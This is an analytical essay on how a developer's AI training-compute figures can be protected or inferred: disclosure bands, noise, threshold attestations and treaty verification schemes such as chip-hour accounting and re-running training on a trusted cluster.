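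The US Census Bureau used ranges for many years in its *County Business Patterns*, which lists employment by industry and county. A small county may have only one or two firms in an industry, so an exact count could reveal a firm's size. For more than half of the entries, the Bureau replaced the count with one of 12 fixed ranges, such as 0 to 19 or 20 to 99 employees. But it also published totals for each state and for broader groups of industries, and the hidden counts had to be consistent with them.

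*Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Autauga County, Alabama. In 2010, the published range for businesses there that provide services to farms and forestry was 0 to 19 employees. The county's published total for the wider sector was 33, and the only other group in it had 27, so subtraction gives 6. The Bureau had altered both published numbers by up to 2% as an extra safeguard, but even allowing for this, the group had between 4.7 and 7.3 employees, so the published range protected little.

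Combining two sources can narrow an estimate even if neither is exact. Register (2012) describes a county industry with nine workplaces and a published range of 20 to 99 employees. A second set of ranges showed that seven of the workplaces had 1 to 4 employees, one had 5 to 9 and one had 10 to 19. Adding up the low ends and the high ends separately gives a total of 22 to 56 employees, a range 57% narrower than the published one.

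Analysts now narrow ranges this way on a large scale. The Indiana Business Research Center's *Filling in the holes* describes a method that recalculates the range for every hidden value ten times, because narrowing one range can narrow others. Eckert and colleagues fitted all the published ranges and totals together, a calculation with millions of unknowns that took a day on a university computing cluster. They wanted usable data for economic research and warn that their estimates may not match the true values. The method still narrows many ranges, and a set of compute reports would be a far smaller calculation.

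It is harder to keep a range wide when several bodies publish separately. Webb and colleagues studied a different US employment census, which 54 bodies own jointly, including the states and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each can publish statistics from its own part of the data. Someone could combine one state's release with the federal one and undo the protection for another state. Statisticians call this a composition attack. AI developers face a similar risk if they report the same figure to the EU, American states and investors, and each recipient publishes a different rounding of it.

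### Undoing the band on the EU form

The EU form has the same weakness within a single document, because it gives national authorities a more precise figure for energy than for compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, they would see 10²⁵ FLOP and about 4.3 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours.

That energy corresponds to about 31 million chip-hours, or between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the usual utilisation. The energy figure narrows the tenfold range in the compute entry to 1.7-fold.

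The range would be threefold if the authority didn't know whether the energy figure covered the whole facility or only the chips. But it would probably know, because the *Model Documentation Form* requires developers to describe how they measured energy, and national authorities see that description.

A developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it by multiplying its chip-hours or compute by a few constants. If it lists the constants in its description of the method, an authority can reverse the calculation and recover the compute with about the same precision as the energy entry.

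There is a second route that doesn't use energy at all. The entry for the test task implies that Llama has about 405 billion active parameters. The form hides the number of parameters behind a range of 100 to 500 billion, but this entry gives it away. The authority would also have the size of the training data to one figure, 2 × 10¹³ tokens, so the true number is between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10¹³. The token formula then gives

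6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (1.5 to 2.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only values from 3.6 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP are consistent with both routes. This 1.5-fold range contains the reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. A precise rival with the same entries would have a typical error of about 1.4 in its efficiency estimate, the same as if it had the exact compute figure.

The training data route fails if the reported figure counts a dataset that the developer used only partly or several times. The energy route is less accurate for unusual hardware. Rivals can't use either route as long as the authorities keep the form confidential, as the AI Act requires. But if the form leaked, or a future law made the same entries public, reporting compute only to the order of magnitude would protect the developer very little.

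### Choosing the width

A statistical office can blur the numbers it publishes but not the data people already have from other sources, as Massell (2006) points out in *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables*, a US Census Bureau paper. The office has to guess what the best-informed outsider knows and then decide how much more uncertainty to add. Some of the software that offices use assumes this outsider knows only that a company's sales are between zero and some upper limit that is at least twice the true value. Rivals of a leading AI developer probably know its compute more precisely than that.

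*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes a common rule under which a number is sensitive if others can estimate a company's contribution to within *q* percent before they see the number and to within *p* percent afterwards. The office publishing the number chooses *p* and *q*. A regulator could apply the same idea to training compute, using factors instead of percentages.

Epoch AI allows a threefold error in either direction for its best public estimates, which is a ninefold range. A tenfold band for one of those models would add almost nothing to public knowledge. For a model in the least certain category, the range is about 960-fold before publication, so a tenfold band would remove most of the uncertainty. A regulator should therefore make the band at least as wide as the range that the best-informed rival already has, though it will usually have to guess that range.

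The Census Bureau's ranges are much narrower than a power of ten, spanning a factor of 2 to 2.5 above 100 employees. If developers reported compute in 2.5-fold bands, a precise rival's typical error would rise only from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.5.

Webb and colleagues argue that small businesses need more protection in relative terms and large ones more in absolute terms. A 20% error for a shop with ten staff is only two people, but it hides more than an error of 20 people does for a resort with 36,000. For compute, only relative error matters, because an efficiency multiplier is a ratio. Tenfold bands give every developer the same relative protection. Small, efficient developers probably have the most to lose from reporting their compute, so there is a case for wider bands at the lower end of the scale.

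### Rounding linked quantities together

If compute is reported as a band, every reported quantity that converts into compute has to be about as coarse. This is easy to do with energy for recent models. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips takes about 10⁴ megawatt-hours, so tenfold energy bands have nearly the same edges as tenfold compute bands. If Llama's energy were reported as a range of 10⁴ to 10⁵ megawatt-hours, the implied compute would be between 0.8 and 13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would not narrow the compute band. As chips become more efficient, the edges will move apart, and the authority would have to adjust the energy bands for later models.

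The developer would also need to report the test task's compute as a range, matching the ranges for parameters, so that it doesn't reveal the model's exact size. Token counts could be reported as powers of ten. With those changes, a national authority could still tell roughly how large each model was, but couldn't calculate its training compute to within a factor of two. The developer would have to leave the constants out of its descriptions of its methods.

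The regulator does not control some other disclosures. A developer may announce its chip-hours or cluster size, or release the weights, and a band does not hide a figure that readers can calculate from this information.

### Fixed edges

The regulator should set the band edges in advance and use the same ones for every developer. If it instead drew a band around each true value, readers could find that value by taking the midpoint. Massell therefore treats a wide range as only part of the protection, and adds that readers shouldn't be able to make a reliably good estimate from the values inside it. Even with fixed edges, readers can judge values near one end more likely. A rival that finds a 24-fold lead implausible will assume that a company with a multiplier between 2.4 and 24 is near the lower figure, so the protection is somewhat weaker than the first table suggests.

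Fixed band edges can't protect a figure that is close to an edge. Moving the edge for that company would itself reveal that its figure was nearby. The regulator can reduce the problem by placing edges at legal thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders may already learn which side of these thresholds a model is on from the rules its developer has to follow, so edges there may reveal nothing new.

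If the band edges change and developers report old models again, the two bands together can narrow the estimate of a model's compute. For example, a model reported first in the band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and later in a band from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ must have used between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Each model should therefore keep the band it first received. All developers also have to use the same rule to convert a value into a band. The EU form doesn't ensure this yet, because it leaves "order of magnitude" undefined.

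### Random noise

Unlike bands, random noise has no edges. The regulator could multiply the true figure by a random factor and publish the result, much as the Census Bureau began to do with employment counts in 2007. Webb and colleagues propose a version for business data and measure its protection with a number, μ, which is smaller when two possible true values are harder to tell apart. In the simplest case, μ is the gap between the two values divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

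Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 powers of ten, the same typical error as a tenfold band, and a rival wants to know whether a company used 4 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap is 0.70 powers of ten, or about 2.4 standard deviations, so μ is about 2.4. If the rival accepts a 5% risk of wrongly choosing the larger figure, the best possible test will choose the larger figure 78% of the time when the company did use that amount.

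The protection weakens with each new release. If separate publications use fresh noise, their strengths combine as

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

Publishing two noisy versions of the same compute figure raises μ to about 3.4, and the rival would then succeed 96% of the time. The regulator can prevent this by generating the noise once and publishing that same number every time. It would still have to count any linked quantity it publishes as a further release of the same information.

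Noise also makes the figure deliberately inaccurate, typically by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction at this strength. That is well outside the 30% tolerance the Commission allows developers, so the regulator would have to collect the real figure and add the noise itself before publication. This wouldn't help a company that doesn't trust the regulator to keep the real figure safe.

### What a regulator loses

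The regulator also loses information if it receives only a band. For one model, the loss is small. A regulator with only public data on other models is in the same position as the outside analyst, whose typical error rises from a factor of 4.3 to 4.9. If the band has an edge at a legal limit, the regulator can still see whether the model is above that limit.

The loss is greater for trends. An authority that wanted to detect a doubling in the pace of research needed about 20 models from the start of a six-month period and 20 from the end. Bands would raise that to about 24 of each if their errors were independent. But leading models tend to use similar amounts of compute, so their errors won't be independent.

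Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so leading models typically take about 17 months to cross a tenfold band. In six months, their compute might rise from 2 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without leaving the band. Because the reported band would be the same, the authority would attribute the whole improvement in capability to better methods. A normal six-month efficiency gain of 2.4 times would look like 5.5 times, close to the sixfold gain expected if research had doubled in speed. The authority could raise a false alarm, then see an apparent drop in efficiency when the models crossed into the next band.

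Coarse figures are also harder to check. The changes that stop a rival from working out the figure behind a band would also stop a regulator from noticing a mistake. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek's claims by comparing its tokens, parameters and chip-hours. If these were all reported in tenfold bands, a developer could understate its compute threefold and the entries might still be consistent with each other.

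Statisticians also lose information when they protect confidential data. *D2.11 guidelines census and demographics* (2024) warns that rounding loses information when an office wants to publish detailed figures. In the census that Webb and colleagues studied, officials withhold about 60% of roughly 3.6 million statistics to protect businesses. In most years, the county ranges in *County Business Patterns* left a gap of 20 to 40 million workers between the lowest and highest possible national employment. The actual total in 2010 was about 112 million.

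A regulator avoids most of these drawbacks if it receives exact figures and applies the bands only to what it passes on. The EU form divides the information this way between the AI Office and national authorities. The remaining risk is that someone steals the exact figures from the regulator.

Chan and colleagues suggest another option, an industry-wide figure for yearly efficiency improvement, ideally split between training and running models. They note that companies might have to train extra models, which they wouldn't use in products, to measure the improvement accurately.

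An industry total can still expose one company if only a few developers contribute. Suppose three companies used 6 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator published the total, 1.12 × 10²⁷. The second company could subtract its own figure and get 6.2 × 10²⁶, within about 3% of the largest company's compute. Massell's paper sets out the test that statistical offices use for this, the p% rule. With one company working alone, a total is unsafe if

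(*p* ÷ 100) × largest contribution > sum of the contributions after the top two

If *p* is 10, the left side is 6 × 10²⁵ and the right side is 2 × 10²⁵, so the office would withhold the total or combine it with others. Frontier AI has few developers and very unequal compute budgets, so totals for the largest models would often fail this test.

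## Can a compute limit be checked without revealing the figure?

A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how much compute it used, but rivals would still learn something about its algorithmic efficiency from the proof. A threshold attestation states that a quantity is above or below a set limit without giving the quantity, and is sometimes independently checked. Anyone who can test the finished model can combine the attestation with benchmark scores to work out a minimum or maximum for the developer's compute multiplier. Researchers have proposed several ways to check a limit while keeping the total secret, mostly for treaties between rival governments, but most of these exist only as designs.

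### What a yes or no gives away

The multiplier is effective compute divided by actual compute. If a model used less compute than some limit, then

multiplier > effective compute ÷ limit

and if it used more, the sign reverses. Suppose an inspector certifies that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model performs as well as the baseline methods would with 5 × 10²⁶. The developer's multiplier must be above 5. It could be 6 or 60.

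| Effective compute, from benchmarks | Multiplier if the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP | Multiplier if the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | More than 0.2 | Less than 0.2 |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | More than 1 | Less than 1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | More than 5 | Less than 5 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | More than 20 | Less than 20 |

A certificate that a model's training compute is below the limit reveals almost nothing if the model is weak, but it reveals a large efficiency lead if the model is very strong. The most efficient developers therefore reveal the most by proving that they complied. A certificate that compute falls between two limits reveals both a minimum and a maximum for the figure.

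The accuracy of the minimum depends on the estimate of effective compute. An outside analyst's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 4.3, so if the calculated minimum is 5, the correct one could easily be 1.2. A rival whose estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 could be fairly sure of at least 3.5. The minimum also has to allow for the age of the baseline.

Compute that the limit doesn't count can also inflate the minimum. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can cut training compute up to about tenfold. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model answers questions can usually cut it about a hundredfold, they estimate. They warn that these figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. Either technique could give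 a developer with ordinary methods a minimum of 5, and a strict limit gives developers a reason to use both.

An inspector who can ask about any limit can also find the total by halving the remaining range with each question. If the total is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, four answers narrow it to a range whose top is 15% above its bottom. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the limits in advance and restrict how many answers the inspector gets.

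### What a common cap gives away

A treaty that caps training compute could expose efficiency even if developers reported nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a cap. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another would set the cap at 10²⁵, and two would set it at 10²⁷. The 10²⁴ cap would have ruled out both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

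Under a cap that low, every developer that wanted the best possible model would train right up to it, so everyone would know everyone else's compute. In the equation C = k ln F + b, the compute term would be the same for all of them, and any difference in capability would come from b, which represents methods and data.

Suppose developers A, B and C all train at the cap, and their models score 2.10, 2.20 and 2.30 on the Rosetta Stone scale. With k at 0.168, B is 1.8 times and C is 3.3 times as efficient as A. With k at 0.12, the lowest of the three Llama values, the ratios are 2.3 and 5.3. The order is the same for any k, so benchmark scores alone would rank the developers by efficiency. Differences in distillation and answer-time compute would also affect the ranking, unless the treaty covered them.

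A higher cap would reveal less. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and many companies would be far below it. Assuming that they trained at the cap would give only a minimum for their multipliers. A company could also hide a lead by deliberately using half the permitted compute. This would lower its model's capability by about 0.12, an amount the best models gain in two to three months. Rivals who assumed it had used the full amount would then estimate its multiplier at half the true value.

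The authority running the treaty would need to know how fast efficiency was improving. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so the limit has to fall over time. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year to hold capability steady. If every developer trained at the cap, the authority could measure this rate from benchmark scores, but so could the developers. A cap would probably also make stolen methods more valuable, because a company could no longer get ahead by using more compute.

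### Who would learn the total

The proposed checks differ in who sees the exact figure and in how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | Who learns the total | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or an auditor read a registry of chip use | The developer and the reader, to within a factor of about 1.7 | Inspectors could start counting chips now, but checks on what the chips did need research |
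| A trusted cluster checks the records and outputs "pass" or "fail" | Only the developer, apart from some clues | Design, with known ways to cheat the re-running step |
| Secure chips sign a statement about the run | Only the developer, if the security holds | Pilot with safety tests, not compute totals |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run | Only the developer | Too slow for large models as of 2023 |
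| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Nobody needs it | Probably feasible with small changes to existing technology |
| Hardware that blocks unapproved runs | Nobody needs it | Design |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Staff who already know it | Common in other fields, with unclear reliability for AI |

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run.

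A data centre with 16,384 H100 chips has about 35 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for about 92% of the total to rule out such a run. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, 21% would be enough. Real runs are well below peak speed and take more chip-hours, so the shares needed in practice would be smaller.

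An inspector who reads the registry learns how many chip-hours each job took and can estimate its compute from that, with the usual uncertainty about utilisation. A treaty could limit who learns this by having an auditor read the registry and announce only whether the developer stayed within the limit. The auditor would still know the figure, and would be as attractive a target for spies as a regulator that collects compute reports.

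*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the records into secure devices that release only a small amount of information, such as a verdict on compliance. It also suggests measuring the chips from outside, for instance with power meters. Inspectors would suspect an undeclared run if the declared jobs seemed unnecessarily slow or the chips used more power than those jobs required. Because compute can be estimated from energy readings, those readings would also have to stay inside the secure devices.

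Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this method. Inspectors would need to know the best utilisation a given job could achieve, because a developer could claim that its chips ran slowly and use the spare time for something else. Keeping the margin of error small might also require one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

### Re-running parts of the training

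Declared jobs could be false, so inspectors need a way to check them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way to do this without showing inspectors the model or the data. The method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Anyone can check that a file matches its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

1. Software built into each chip saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments.
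2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the settings, the data in order and regular copies of the model. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these.
3. The inspectors examine a random sample of chips and choose which stretches of training to check.
4. The developer loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a group of computers with no outside connection that both sides accept. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and repeats the chosen stretches of training.
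5. The cluster compares the results with the saved copies, allowing for small random differences between chips, and outputs "passed" or "failed".

The cluster can then test whether the run followed the rules, including a limit on total compute. In Baker and colleagues' design for such a cluster, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected side guards the room, blocks radio signals and searches people for storage devices as they leave.

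Although the verdict is a single word, the process gives inspectors other information. The hashes in the second step include a sequence for the training data, and counting those hashes would show how many pieces of data the developer used. With that count and an estimate of the model's active parameters, inspectors could make a fair estimate of compute. The developer could prevent this by bundling the data into blocks of a size it kept secret.

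Passing the check also sets a weaker upper bound on compute than it seems to. Shavit's inspectors look for traces of the model from after it crossed the limit, and a run that barely crosses it leaves almost none. The method guarantees a high chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A pass at 10²⁶ FLOP therefore rules out only runs above 2 × 10²⁶, and the minimum multiplier in the earlier example falls from 5 to 2.5. Shavit suggests testing against half the limit to compensate, though that would also flag some runs that stayed within the limit.

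A lower limit requires many more inspections. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 of them. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to check about 60. Shavit estimates that covering 10 million chips worldwide at 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

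These are calculations, and Shavit describes the system as a high-level design. The hardest open problem is stopping a developer from inventing a false training record that leads to the same model. The cluster's re-running step builds on an earlier protocol called proof-of-learning, which later papers found ways to defeat. Shavit wants a stronger version that would work even against a developer using more compute on the deception than on the original run.

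The method also requires a developer to put its model, data and training code into the cluster to avoid disclosing one number. A leak from the cluster would harm the developer far more than a regulator leaking its FLOP total. A company that trusts its own government would therefore risk less by filing the figure confidentially. Re-running makes more sense between rival governments, which have no authority they both trust.

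### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

The AI chips could also do the checking. Some already have a feature called Confidential Computing, in which several parties supply encrypted data and agree in advance on the only program that may read it. The chip runs that program and signs the result. For a compute limit, the program could add up the operations, and the chip could sign a statement that the total was below the limit without revealing the total.

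Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute tried existing versions of the feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The pilot ran confidential safety tests on AI models, a much smaller job than tracking a training run over months. Checking a limit would also require a complete record, so that a developer couldn't delete the evidence of a run. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work, but only a limited version of the signed records exists so far.

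They also expect determined attackers to get past the security of current chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need to trust the hardware. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such proofs couldn't efficiently handle long training runs of models with billions of parameters, and proposed using them only for small facts, such as how much a model changed between two saved copies. The method may have improved since then. But even a perfect proof about one run wouldn't show that the developer had done no other runs, so inspectors would still have to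 account for the remaining chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten list "proof of training (cryptographic)" in four of the eight sets of proposals, including a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The label covers more than purely cryptographic methods, since their example, Shavit's design, uses cryptographic hashes but relies on a trusted cluster to do the checking.

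### Checks that don't need a total

Some methods make a forbidden run impractical, so nobody has to measure its compute. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could still run a model for users, but it couldn't efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see any code.

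Whether this works depends on the cap. At peak speed, 128 H100 chips perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. They would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about three months to reach 10²⁴, the strictest cap in the proposals.

Another approach adds a secure processor to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests governments could eventually use such hardware to verify that no training run exceeds a FLOP limit without international approval. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The hardware wouldn't have to report how much compute a run used, but the authority would still learn from a request for approval that a developer planned to exceed the limit, and roughly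 when.

### Undeclared chips

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and 1,000 perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵. To certify that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to find facilities that are easy to miss. If a developer did part of the training in a facility they missed, its multiplier would look higher than it was.

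A developer could also exceed the limit by hiding some compute in a declared data centre and some in a secret one, with each amount too small to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. This would make cheating harder but require more precise measurements.

Inspectors could learn from a developer's staff what they can't observe directly. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in private and ask only questions from an agreed list. An engineer could confirm that a run stayed below the limit without saying how much compute it used, and governments could introduce such interviews without new technology. Baker and colleagues note that Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, though many of them may not have known the model's total compute. A developer planning to cheat could tell only a small,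 carefully chosen group, and automating AI research may reduce the number of people who would need to know.
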